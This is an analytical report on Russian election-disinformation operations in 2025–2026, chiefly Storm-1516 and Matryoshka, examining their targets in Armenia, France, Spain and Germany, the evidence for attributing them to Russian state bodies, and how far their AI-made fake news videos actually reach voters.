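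Storm-1516 targeted Armenia more than any other country in the year to April 2026, with over 30 campaigns in ISD's data. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45, a higher count probably in part because it was published after the vote. The first, in April 2025, was a video in which a supposedly underage girl accused Pashinyan of rape. Later stories claimed that he ran brothels, bought mansions abroad and let France dump nuclear waste in Armenia. Two of the operation's stories appeared on the Turkish service of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which soon removed them.

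The strongest evidence of AI use in the Armenian campaign comes from its written articles. For *NOISE WITHOUT EFFECT*, a CheckFirst study, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) downloaded 37,370 articles from 56 Storm-1516 websites aimed at Armenians and found that 95% were duplicates. The operators had used language models to rewrite articles, some apparently taken from real Armenian news sites, and had not checked the results. Six sites published a model's reply that it was waiting for a text to rephrase and present as its own writing. Nine sites carried 109 copies of a model's refusal to rewrite a text because it was not a journalistic article. These messages are better evidence of AI use than a detector score, since no human journalist would write them.

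Marinier and Châtelet also documented Matryoshka's use of forged print media. On 14 April CheckFirst received an email with a fake cover of the French magazine La Tribune that showed Pashinyan beside Zelensky. The message said that President Emmanuel Macron was creating "a second Zelensky" in Armenia.

Pashinyan won the election. In August, DFRLab researchers concluded that Armenian media had been resilient against content from Russia.

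### France, before the 2027 presidential election

While tracing the Armenian sites, Marinier and Châtelet found 17 more Storm-1516 domains aimed at France's municipal elections of March 2026. The two groups of sites shared four server addresses, one of which hosted eight of the French sites and three of the Armenian ones. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated customers often share a server, but the operators had also registered both groups at around the same time. The French sites published nothing until early March. Macron was a subject of 643 of their articles.

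By summer, the operators had moved on to people who might succeed President Emmanuel Macron. In late July 2026, French authorities detected a campaign against Raphaël Glucksmann, a left-wing member of the European Parliament and critic of the Kremlin who was expected to run for president in 2027. A false story about a plot to boost his candidacy appeared on a copy of the website of Blast, a French outlet. Glucksmann said that it included false documents, AI imitations of voices and a "completely fake video", according to *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

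If Glucksmann's description is accurate, this case contains nearly everything HUR listed, including a real outlet's branding, synthetic voices and an invented scandal about a politician who opposes Moscow. But Glucksmann was the target, and AFP did not report a test of the voices. The link to Storm-1516 comes from an anonymous source in the French security services. Euronews' *Présidentielle de 2027* (2026) reports that Glucksmann said France's defence and security secretariat had informed him of the campaign, so he was probably not guessing.

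AFP's source said Storm-1516 also spread false information on social media in July about the health of Edouard Philippe, a centrist former prime minister whom many considered the candidate best placed to beat the far right. The source suspected the same operation was behind a February effort to link Macron to Epstein.

ntv's *Wie Russland mit Fakes und KI Frankreichs Wahlkampf beeinflussen soll* (2026) reported that the interference apparently favoured the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen. That would be consistent with the choice of Glucksmann and Philippe, who would both be her rivals. It is much thinner evidence of a preference than in Germany, where ISD found no attack on the AfD in 269 posts.

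### Spain, November 2026

Spain held a snap parliamentary election on 29 November. On 11 November, eight days before HUR's statement, Antibot4Navalny published its findings on a Matryoshka campaign about the vote. This is the documented campaign closest in date to HUR's statement, but it only partly fits HUR's description.

Most of the videos were about the economy. In one, styled as an El País report, the makers blamed Spain's housing crisis on sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine. In a fake Euronews report, they presented a Spanish railway disaster and protests by French students as signs of decline supposedly caused by aid to Kyiv. In a fake AFP report, they claimed without a source that 71% of Europeans doubt that elections can improve their situation. They also forged a cover of the French newspaper La Croix, with the headline "Elections Will Change Nothing" above a photograph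 of Spanish voters. These examples come from The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

The operators also invented statements by experts. In a fake France 24 report, the economist Jordi Galí supposedly called for Catalonia to become independent and for Germany to split into East and West again, arguing that small states could more easily resist Brussels. Few Spanish voters are likely to have strong views on dividing Germany, so the operators had probably reused a theme from the summer and added Catalonia to it. Another economist, Xavier Sala-i-Martin, supposedly wanted Spain to leave the EU.

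HUR described lies about politicians' crimes and indecent behaviour, but the Spanish videos in The Insider's account contain none. The operators told voters that one pro-Ukrainian force would simply replace another, and did not try to help one Spanish party against another. The Insider described each video without mentioning AI voices or faces. On current evidence, the Spanish case supports HUR's claims that the videos pose as news and concern EU elections, but not its claim that AI produces them.

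Three outlets covered the campaign within a day, but all relied on Antibot4Navalny, which gave its material to The Insider and the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es. Maldita.es' *La operación rusa ‘Matrioska’ lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026) adds that X had already deleted several of the posts and suspended some of the accounts for breaking its rules. *Inside Russia’s Matryoshka Campaign, Designed to Sway Spanish Voters Ahead of Elections*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, repeats Antibot4Navalny's findings and adds no evidence. The attribution to Matryoshka therefore depends on the judgement of one group, although it has a good record.

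### What the operators reuse and what they change

| Election | Main targets | Local material | AI use on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova, September 2025 | Maia Sandu and her party | Union with Romania, the breakaway region of Transnistria | Deepfake rap, AI voice-overs |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Ukrainians, Péter Magyar, Tisza | Conscription, threats to Orbán | AI newsreaders of unknown origin |
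| Armenia, June 2026 | Nikol Pashinyan | The Church, Turkey, ties with France | Celebrity voices, rewritten articles |
| France, 2027 | Raphaël Glucksmann, Edouard Philippe | A copy of the outlet Blast | Imitated voices, according to Glucksmann |
| Spain, November 2026 | Sanctions, EU membership | Housing, Catalonia | None in The Insider's account |

The campaigns make similar accusations against different targets. Storm-1516's operators showed supposed ballot fraud in Germany in February 2025, in Moldova that September and in Germany again a year later. Matryoshka's accusations against Sandu's party involved dead voters, and its accusations against the CDU involved dead residents' social media pages. A fake Euronews report called Moldova "Epstein's island", and within a year Storm-1516 had linked a Hungarian politician to Epstein and was suspected of doing the same to Macron. Politicians'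 health is another common subject, with claims that Sandu had schizophrenia and Pashinyan had cancer.

ISD's Maristany de las Casas considered most of the German stories recycled, but he did not give a count. Similarity between accusations is weak evidence of recycling, because people invent stories of corruption, adultery and poor health about politicians everywhere. A reused clip such as the James Marsters video is much stronger evidence, although that one did not come from an earlier election.

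The operators' reuse of claims also helps fact-checkers. Those in Warsaw or Rome can read what the operators claimed about Pashinyan and Merz and expect to see much of it again.

Storm-1516 adapts more to each country than Matryoshka does. Matryoshka's makers published in Romanian and Russian as well as English for Moldova, but relied on English in Hungary and Germany. Storm-1516's operators register websites with Armenian addresses, write in Hungarian and buy advertisements that appear only in the target country. The Gnida Project attributes this to contractors who know the region and its language. It noticed, for example, that most of the Hungarian videos were vertical, with unusual dimensions, as if one supplier had made them.

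In nearly every country, the operators attacked whoever stood in the way of a government friendlier to Moscow. Sandu, Pashinyan and Glucksmann openly oppose Russian influence, so they are obvious targets. Magyar had not promised Kyiv much, but the operators seem to have attacked him mainly because he could defeat Orbán. Spain is the exception, perhaps because the operators saw no major party there worth helping.

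### Which elections HUR could have meant

HUR said that Russia had stepped up its election disinformation in Central Europe. The region has no fixed borders, but the term usually covers Germany, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Austria, and rarely France or Spain. The newest campaign that researchers had documented by the time of HUR's statement was therefore outside that region.

HUR's text does not make clear which election it meant. Germany's September elections are the most likely, since Germany is the only country HUR named. Hungary also fits, but it had voted seven months earlier. HUR may instead have meant an upcoming election. Euronews' *Matryoshka* (2026), published five days after the statement, lists Poland, France and Italy among the countries due to vote in the coming months, and of these three only Poland is in Central Europe. The AI-generated taxi signs that circulated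 in August were an attempt to turn Poles and Ukrainians against each other, but they had nothing to do with a vote.

Some evidence points to an increase, at least until the summer. ISD found 269 posts about the German elections in ten weeks on X alone, compared with just over 100 about Armenia in 18 weeks on four platforms. The Armenian count left out the final month before the vote, when activity usually rises, so the real gap was probably smaller. Maristany de las Casas said only that the German volume rivalled the campaigns in Hungary and Armenia. None of these figures covers October or November.

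## Who is behind the videos

HUR blamed "Russian intelligence services" for the videos. Most researchers who study Matryoshka make a weaker claim, calling it "pro-Russian" or "aligned with the Kremlin". Viewers could not tell from a fake Der Spiegel report alone whether a volunteer in Belgrade, a Moscow advertising agency or a GRU officer had made it.

### Four meanings of "Russian"

An official who calls a video Russian may mean that Russian speakers made it, that it serves the Kremlin's aims, that the Russian state commissioned it from private firms, or that an intelligence service directed the work. These claims get progressively harder to prove.

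| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russian speakers made the video | Language errors, drafts or file names in Russian | Russian speakers live in many countries |
| It serves the Kremlin's aims | A consistent choice of messages and targets | Volunteers and local parties can share those aims |
| The Russian state commissioned it | Contracts, payments, messages between officials and a firm | The firm may have other clients, or exaggerate its work |
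| An intelligence service directed it | Orders, identified officers, money from the service | Another part of the state may be in charge |

A Russian operation doesn't need Russian speakers at every stage. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, has worked on one called Storm-1516.

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and a Ukrainian one, sorts evidence of who is behind an operation into three kinds: technical traces such as server addresses and payment records, behavioural evidence of how the operators work, and contextual evidence of what they say and who benefits. The report also adapts a scale from cyber security that runs from operations a state ignores to those its own staff carry out. If officials repeat an operation's stories, for example, that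 helps to show that the state encouraged it. To show that the state coordinated or ordered it, investigators usually need procurement contracts, evidence of technical help or proof of direct command. Most of that is in company files or classified intelligence, so outside researchers can often show only that an operation suits Moscow.

If an agency expresses "high confidence" without saying which scale it uses, readers can't turn that into a percentage. Under the British government's yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90%, but in two frameworks that Smith and colleagues compare, "high confidence" starts at 60%.

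### A Russian abbreviation and a working week

The Spanish post that called the FDP the "SvDP" used an abbreviation of the party's Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*. The party's Ukrainian name begins with *Vilna*, so the abbreviation in a Ukrainian draft should have been different.

The error appears in one post out of 269, and it suggests a Russian speaker, but many people in Germany, Israel and the Baltic states also speak Russian. Someone who wanted to frame Russia could plant such an error, but they would also have had to produce hundreds of anti-Ukrainian videos over three years to make the deception convincing. The early fakes that appeared on Russian-language Telegram channels before they reached X also suggest a Russian origin.

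The Monday-to-Friday routine suggests that the operators have jobs, but it doesn't identify their employer. Public holidays would be a better test because they differ between countries. The emails to fact-checkers stopped over the Ascension Day weekend in 2024, but that would fit an office in either western Europe or Moscow, because Ascension fell on 9 May that year, when Russians celebrate Victory Day. The 269 German posts don't help, because Russia has no public holiday between 24 June and 1 September. Researchers could check whether the operators also stop on 12 June and 4 November, which are holidays in Russia but ordinary working days in Berlin and Kyiv.

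The choice of targets is stronger evidence of whose interests the operators serve, because few interests other than Moscow's connect the German, Armenian and Spanish campaigns. In Germany the operators attacked five of seven well-known parties and spared the AfD and the BSW. If they had spared two parties at random, the chance of sparing those two would have been one in 21. An AfD supporter would spare the AfD but would have less reason to spare the BSW, which competes for some of the same protest voters. A German partisan would have little reason to invent a cancer diagnosis for Armenia's prime minister. The Insider reported that in the Spanish campaign the operators presented lifting the sanctions against Russia as a way out of economic decline.

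Russian speakers very likely work on Matryoshka, and the operation almost certainly serves Kremlin aims, but neither point shows who funds it.

### Who pays for Matryoshka

DW wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet established a definitive link between Matryoshka and the Russian state. In the same article, Julia Smirnova of CeMAS said this was a Russian campaign "with a very high degree of probability". She thought private companies with experience in digital marketing and political influence had probably carried it out on the state's behalf.

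Four security sources gave a similar account that week, telling Reuters that the German authorities were confident that someone in Russia was centrally coordinating the campaigns through a network of companies, according to European Pravda. Officials can use intercepts and company data that Smirnova can't, so their view adds to hers. But the sources were anonymous, and the coordinator they described could be a ministry, the president's staff or the GRU. The German Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who called the campaign "directed" by the Russian state spoke on the record, but she didn't name a service either.

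In a warning on 12 August, the BfV linked the German videos to Matryoshka, which it regards as Russian. In the passages The Insider quoted, the BfV said whose strategic interests the smears served, but not who ordered them.

Viginum made a similarly limited judgement that month about a campaign against Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister who is running for president in 2027. Attal had filed a complaint over the campaign, and The Insider had found eight fake videos imitating Le Monde, France 24 and other French media. Viginum told AFP that it linked the campaign to the "pro-Russian" Matryoshka network with a high degree of confidence. That confidence was about which operation had made the videos and did not extend to the Russian state's role.

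In September, Maristany de las Casas urged the German intelligence services to begin proceedings to attribute Matryoshka publicly, as they had done with Storm-1516. This suggests he did not think the BfV's warning had already done so. Recorded Future called the operation "Russia-aligned" in 2024, and Maristany de las Casas was still using much the same term two years later.

Hanhijärvi is more definite, writing that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations firm, developed Matryoshka as well as Doppelganger and Operation Undercut. If she is right, the case that the Russian state commissioned Matryoshka is very strong, because the firm's work for the Kremlin is well documented. But she makes this claim in one sentence and cites an article about files that leaked from the SDA in 2024. DW and ISD both wrote after her and did not treat the question as settled.

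The security company Silent Push reported technical fingerprints connecting a Moldovan campaign, which it attributed to Matryoshka, to a Russian news site called Absatz. Smith and colleagues call this kind of evidence technical, and it is harder to explain away than a choice of targets. But it leads to a media outlet, and investigators would still have to show who gave that outlet its instructions.

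The only public argument that connects Matryoshka to an intelligence service is indirect. DW reported that the Gnida Project had found direct technical and thematic links between Storm-1516, which DW described as controlled by the GRU, and fake media campaigns similar to Matryoshka. Those links don't involve Matryoshka itself. Many forgers copy broadcasters' logos, and two contractors with the same customer could also share servers or stories. The finding therefore makes a GRU role in Matryoshka more plausible but does not establish one.

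### The Kremlin's contractor

The best evidence that Russian officials commission fake news comes from leaks about the SDA. In 2024, an FBI agent said in an affidavit that the firm was under the "direction and control" of the Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. A newer set of leaked files covers the firm's work in 2025 and its plans for 2026. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen documents, including screenshots from a chat system that SDA employees shared with Kremlin officials.

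The participants used aliases such as "Bruce Lee" and "Immanuel Kant". A spreadsheet in the leak matches one alias, "Kristin Kiler", to Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the Presidential Administration whom the EU sanctioned in 2024. She appears to have overseen funding and demanded explanations from the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, after the previous leak. In one message she was waiting for approval from "SVK", which are the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff.

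One plan for 2026 resembles part of HUR's accusation. Under the title "AI News", it proposes three projects aimed at France that would produce hundreds of videos for six social networks. The plan shows that a contractor under Kremlin supervision, or the Kremlin itself, intended to mass-produce AI news videos for an EU country. It doesn't prove that anyone made the videos, and Laine and colleagues do not connect it to Matryoshka. They also caution that many of the files have no clear author.

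*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider, is based on hacked correspondence between the firm and the Presidential Administration. According to Lyndell, the team includes Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of Moscow's diplomatic university, who write stories in several languages and pass them off as Western media reports, while designers make deepfakes. In June 2024, an operative was assigned to find material about the Paris Olympics "for discrediting and planting", including guides to protection against terrorism and infections. Matryoshka's operators were spreading fake reports about the Games around the same time. The overlap suggests a link, but the Olympics were an obvious subject for any Russian propagandist that summer.

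The SDA also compiled a folder for the Presidential Administration with coverage of its supposed successes. It included a false story that President Zelensky had bought a yacht, which had appeared on DC Weekly, a site founded by Dougan. According to the Gnida Project, Dougan was running fake media sites for Storm-1516 at the time. Either the SDA had a part in Storm-1516's work, or it took credit for work it hadn't done. Contractors have a reason to exaggerate when they report to a client, so the folder is better evidence that the Presidential Administration was the client than that the SDA did the work.

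Researchers have had the same difficulty with a false story that Zelensky bought his mother a Dubai apartment. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* uses the leaked files to link the story to the SDA. The Gnida Project concluded in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that Storm-1516's team wrote reports in the same leak about corruption claims against Zelensky and an invented mansion in Marseille for Armenia's prime minister. It thinks the chat server probably served a group of contractors, not only the SDA. That would explain why one official could read reports from operations that outsiders regard as separate.

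The leaked files have only peripheral links to Russian intelligence. They include a report on an operation in which men left pig heads outside mosques in the Paris area. A Serbian court convicted three men over it and found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them. The Gnida Project considers it highly likely that "Edward Bernays", who discussed such operations with Zakharova, is connected to the GRU. Nobody has identified him, so the project is inferring this from what he talked about.

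### Storm-1516 and the GRU

The evidence that an intelligence service is involved is much stronger for Storm-1516, because several governments have named people, organisations and payments. Viginum concluded in May 2025 that the operation met its criteria for foreign digital interference. It identified Dougan as a participant, along with people from the circles of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, and Alexander Dugin, a nationalist philosopher. It also obtained information about Yury Khoroshenky, whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating Storm-1516. Viginum called him a "potential" officer of GRU Unit 29155, which is known for sabotage abroad.

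French diplomats used stronger language than Viginum's analysts. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the same day, describes Storm-1516 as "created by Russia as part of its information war". The two texts have different purposes, and a quotation about Storm-1516 attributed only to "France" could come from either.

The US Treasury had already sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidising deepfakes and other disinformation about candidates in the 2024 American election, according to DFRLab. The Gnida Project adds that the Treasury accused a GRU unit of giving the CGE and its helpers in America money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 websites. This is the published allegation closest to HUR's, because it describes an intelligence service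 paying for AI to make disinformation about an election. But it concerns the United States in 2024, and it involves a server for fake websites rather than a studio for fake news videos.

On 12 December 2025, almost ten months after its federal election, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. The German government said it could now "state definitively" that Russia was behind the Storm-1516 campaign, according to Euronews. Press accounts differ on how directly the government blamed the GRU. Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) reported clear evidence that the GRU was involved in both Storm-1516 and a cyberattack on German air traffic control. Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* attributes the cyberattack to the GRU, but says the government has "credible information" about the CGE's part in the disinformation.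 The Geopost also names the Double-Headed Eagle movement and says the GRU supports both organisations.

The three accounts are compatible if Berlin was certain that Russia ran the campaign and somewhat less certain about the chain of command. The Russian embassy's version, as TASS reported it, gives the GRU a larger role. The embassy said German diplomats had claimed that Russian state agencies, "in particular, the GRU", controlled the groups, and it called their proof "alleged". Germany did not publish the intelligence, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust a government that had taken ten months over the question and was prepared to face diplomatic consequences.

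| Person or body | Alleged role in Storm-1516 | Who has accused or sanctioned them |
|---|---|---|
| Yury Khoroshenky | GRU officer who finances and coordinates | Ukrainian intelligence; Viginum with reservations |
| Center for Geopolitical Expertise | Organises and subsidises content | US Treasury, Germany |
| Double-Headed Eagle | Helps to run the campaign | Germany |
| John Mark Dougan | Fake websites, probably some content | Viginum, EU sanctions of December 2025 |
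| Foundation to Battle Injustice | May produce content | Bloomberg's reporting; under EU sanctions |

Russia awarded Dougan a state medal for his "fight in the information war" in the month that the EU sanctioned him, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. The medal suggests that the Russian government knew about his work, but it doesn't prove that he took orders. His role may have shrunk. The Gnida Project found no clear evidence that he had worked on the websites since the start of 2025, although it recognised his voice in the narration of one campaign.

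Some of the most detailed claims come from Kyiv. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian outlet, summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which Ukrainian intelligence said that Unit 29155 had paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools, and that Khoroshenky coordinated the group. The Ukrainian Week's summary of the same investigation instead says he coordinated between Storm-1516 and the hacking group Ember Bear. Meduza doesn't specify which Ukrainian service supplied the information. If it was HUR, Bloomberg's report doesn't independently support HUR's statement.

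Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Kiriyenko directs Russia's information war against the West. That fits the leaked chats, in which Zakharova shared what look like Storm-1516's own reports with "Edward Bernays". The GRU may supply the money and officers while the Presidential Administration sets priorities, or the two may only share information. The Gnida Project wrote that the GRU's exact role was "not entirely clear".

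The GRU has probably financed and guided important parts of Storm-1516, but the evidence that it commands the whole operation is weaker.

Doppelganger involves a similar mixture of companies and intelligence officers. The Insider reported that the EU's July 2023 sanctions over the campaign covered the SDA and a company owned by the state defence group Rostec, as well as several officers from GRU Unit 54777, which specialises in psychological operations. A Russian campaign can therefore involve both a private firm and an intelligence service. Hanhijärvi describes the agencies and contractors as rivals whose efforts often overlap or conflict, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a particular video.

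### AI videos that may have nothing to do with Russia

HUR's description of AI voices and false stories about politicians also fits videos that people make for money. One TikTok clip, with more than 360,000 views, paired real footage of Chancellor Merz with an AI voice saying that the government had fixed petrol at €3 a litre. DW traced it to what looked like a content farm, a group of accounts that mass-produce cheap videos from templates. A similar clip imitated Donald Trump's voice. The detector Hive rated that voice 99% likely to be AI-generated, but the score doesn't indicate who made the clip.

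Eva Maitland of NewsGuard told DW that the low quality and high volume of such videos pointed to income as the more likely motive. TikTok pays creators only if they have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, so a content farm has to build a following. Matryoshka's operators post from accounts with hardly any followers and tag newsrooms, which earns them nothing. Investigators can use this difference when the videos look alike. The test is imperfect because a propagandist can also collect advertising money, and DW warned that the true motives are hard to determine.

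The 47 German-language YouTube channels with synthetic experts that Euronews covered are harder to attribute, because they could serve either a Russian sponsor or someone who wants clicks. Nothing published about them is comparable to the SvDP slip, and no official has tied them to a known operation. The best evidence would probably be the bank account that receives any advertising revenue, which Google, YouTube's owner, should be able to identify. Until someone examines that account, the channels' operator should be treated as unknown.

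Political parties also make AI videos. Orbán's party used them heavily in Hungary, and ISD has studied the AfD's use of AI during the German elections. Some of these videos may well please Moscow, for instance if they oppose aid to Ukraine, but a party that publishes a video under its own name is campaigning, however misleading the video is. Calling it foreign influence would require evidence, beyond its message, that someone abroad made or paid for it. The anonymous TikTok accounts that attacked Péter Magyar are harder to classify because nobody has shown whether their owners were Hungarian, Russian or both.

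### Do officials blame Russia too readily?

Critics can make a good case that those accusing Russia have motives to do so. Ukrainian officials want European support, and European politicians may prefer to believe in a foreign plot than to consider that voters might dislike them. When Raphaël Glucksmann learned of the campaign against him, he wrote that "the Russian security services" had begun operations against the French election. AFP's source, in a report carried by The Straits Times, more cautiously traced the campaign to a network that others had linked to Russian intelligence.

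Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A claim by Ukrainian intelligence can pass through Bloomberg to Meduza and The Ukrainian Week, and a careless reader may count four sources instead of one. Smith and colleagues advise analysts to consider how trustworthy an "inherited attribution" is, meaning one taken from somebody else. Confusing two operations can have a similar effect. UNITED24 Media wrote that Storm-1516 operates with "a strategy known as 'Matryoshka'". A reader who believes this could apply the evidence linking Storm-1516 to the GRU to Matryoshka, although nobody has published evidence of a link between Matryoshka and the GRU.

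Blaming Russia too often may help it. According to one message in the leaked files, Russia's image as a global power grows stronger as it takes part in more influence campaigns. Hanhijärvi notes that Russian operators treat Western media attention as a measure of success.

Officials can reply that covert operations are designed to look domestic, and that nobody attributes the successful ones to Russia, so the known cases may understate Moscow's role. The agencies with the most to lose from a mistaken attribution have also been fairly cautious. Germany took months to attribute Storm-1516, Viginum used the word "potential" for a man others had called a GRU officer, and the BfV did not name a service behind Matryoshka.

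The reply works well for named operations that several agencies have studied for years, but not for general phrases such as "Russian AI videos", which can cover both a content farm's videos about petrol prices and a Hungarian party's advertisements. HUR used such a phrase and named no operation, so the criticism applies more to its statement than to the German or French findings.

### The level the evidence supports

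The videos in HUR's statement, with their stolen media logos and generated voices, mostly resemble Matryoshka's. Public evidence suggests that the Russian state probably commissioned these from private firms. The main evidence is from Reuters' security sources, Smirnova's judgement and Hanhijärvi's sentence about the SDA. The leaks also show that the Kremlin buys this sort of work. No one has published a contract, a payment or an order for a particular Matryoshka video.

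Intelligence services may be behind Matryoshka, as HUR claims, but this is unproven. The claim has stronger support for the invented crimes and sex scandals on HUR's list, if Storm-1516 produced them. Even in that case, the leaked chats suggest that the Presidential Administration, which is not an intelligence service, has at least as much say as the GRU.

HUR's claim would have been better supported if it had blamed the Russian state as a whole. An intercepted order from a GRU officer to Matryoshka's makers would justify blaming Russian intelligence specifically. If those makers had a contract with Zakharova's office and no intelligence officer was involved, HUR would be right that Russia was responsible but wrong about which institution.

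## Whether the videos reach and change anyone

Matryoshka's videos seem to reach far fewer people than their view counts suggest, and none of the investigations of the German campaign measured its effect on beliefs or votes. HUR's claim is about intent, so it could be true even if every video failed. Whether the campaigns work still matters, because a nuisance and a threat to elections call for different responses.

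### From a plan to a destabilized country

The makers of the video that accused Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, of killing a tennis player evidently wanted to damage him, but that doesn't mean anyone watched it. X shows a view count under each post, but software can inflate it. Some of the real viewers may be researchers, or people abroad who can't vote in Berlin. A Berliner who watches the video may not believe it, and one who does may have already planned to vote against Wegner's party. Even if the party lost a few hundred votes because of the video, Berlin would still have an orderly election and a working government.

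The videos could also destabilize a country without changing how anyone votes. If many supporters of a losing party think that officials destroyed their ballots, they may reject the result.

A rough calculation shows how little view counts establish about whether the videos reach and change anyone. According to DW, many of the fake posts about the German elections had tens of thousands of views, and some had more than 100,000. If each of the 269 posts in ISD's collection had 50,000 views, the total would be about 13.5 million.

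| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed views | 13,450,000 | 13,450,000 |
| Share that come from real people | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those people who can vote in the election | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those voters who change their vote | 1% | 5% |
| Changed votes | 67 | 13,450 |

The percentages are guesses, and the calculation counts every view as a different person, which exaggerates both results. Neither column is absurd, yet the high result is 200 times the low one. The 13.5 million figure does not measure impact on its own, because it leaves out the three numbers needed to estimate it.

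### How analysts recognise bought views

X adds a view when a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past without playing the video, and it can count the same user more than once. The view count therefore overstates how many people watched the video, even when all the views come from real users. Inauthentic amplification, meaning views, likes or shares from bots or bought accounts, inflates the count further.

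Maristany de las Casas describes a Matryoshka post with 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments. It was the only post on an account with two followers. One like for every 272 views isn't conclusive, since people scroll past plenty of real posts without reacting. The lack of comments is more suspicious. Matryoshka's stories are about murder, sexual abuse and election fraud, and it is hard to imagine 100,000 people seeing one without anybody writing an angry reply. An account with two followers also needs someone else to bring it an audience, such as a popular user who reposts it, and that would normally lead to further reposts and arguments.

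The timing is better evidence. ISD's analysts saw another post go from nine views to 114,600 in a few minutes. They also tracked the likes on one post with Brandwatch, a social media monitoring program, and found that all of them arrived in a single spike within an hour of publication. Real attention usually builds as people share a post, then tails off over hours or days as users in other time zones see it.

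The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) covered the first 16 of Matryoshka's midterm videos in September. In them, American actors seemed to denounce Democrats under CNN's logo. The article gave no view figures, but Bloomberg published some in an investigation on 16 October. A week later, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) summarised Bloomberg's finding that the clips could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour, after which the counter stopped. The clips drew almost no likes or reposts.

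Meduza's article adds no second measurement, so the October reports rest on Bloomberg's work. Six weeks earlier, ISD had published its own observations of posts about a different country. The two sets of findings support each other well. The frozen counter is especially hard to explain innocently, because if a platform suddenly recommended a video to many people, some of them would come back to it, share it or find it the next day.

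Odessa Journal, summarising ISD's research from 2025, mentions TikTok videos with ten times more likes than views. People normally see a video before they like it, so the likes were apparently bought without enough views to match. On Bluesky, Matryoshka's posts averaged less than one like each. Bluesky doesn't display view counts, so the operators can inflate little except reactions.

Fake engagement is an ordinary commercial product. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, compares platforms partly by the price of fake engagement, how quickly it arrives and how much of it the platform removes. Matryoshka's operators have several possible reasons to buy it. High numbers may lead X's software to recommend a post, or convince a newsroom that the story needs a response. They also look good in a report to whoever pays for the campaign.

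In Hungary, a fake DW video report claimed that Ukrainian refugees had died while trying to set off a bomb near the prime minister's office. It reached about 100,000 views through coordinated amplification, according to Daily News Hungary. The view count does not measure how many people watched or where they lived.

Maristany de las Casas told DW that the campaign's impact was "really not that significant, as we can see from this artificial amplification". The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because bought views make the view count useless as proof that the real audience is small. The better evidence is that the campaign drew hardly any comments, shares or followers from real people. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS independently reached the same view in September, telling DW that the reach of Matryoshka's videos was mostly inauthentic.

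Storm-1516 probably reaches more people. On 20 October its operators released videos falsely accusing James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the US Senate, of sexual assault, and one post displayed more than 1.3 million views, Meduza reported, citing NBC News. That figure comes from the same sort of counter and is just as doubtful. But Storm-1516 works through influencers who already have followers, so a large share of the views could be real.

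The best European audience figure for any of these campaigns is much smaller. Storm-1516's two Facebook advertisements about conscription reached more than 20,000 people in Hungary. Facebook estimates how many separate accounts in each country saw an advertisement, so this figure is closer to a count of potential voters than any figure from X. Hungary has roughly eight million voters, so the advertisements reached about one in 400.

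### What exposure did in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) compared what people saw from a covert Russian campaign with what they later thought and how they voted. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran the campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans several times during the election year. With the respondents' permission, they also examined which Twitter accounts each person followed, to estimate how many of the agency's posts had appeared in that person's feed.

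One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures. Most exposure was among people who strongly identified as Republicans and so were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway. Posts by ordinary news media and American politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

The study was observational, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between people who saw many of the posts and people who saw few. They studied one platform, mostly written posts, and a period before convincing voice clones. They also didn't study the hacked Democratic emails that Russian intelligence passed to the press that year, which got far more attention than the tweets. Despite these limits, the result is a useful warning, because Americans spent years debating millions of Russian posts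 that had mostly gone to people who needed no persuading.

No one has published a comparable study of the 2026 campaigns. Such a study would be harder because Matryoshka's accounts have almost no followers, so researchers can't use follower lists to work out who saw the posts.

### Experiments with deepfakes

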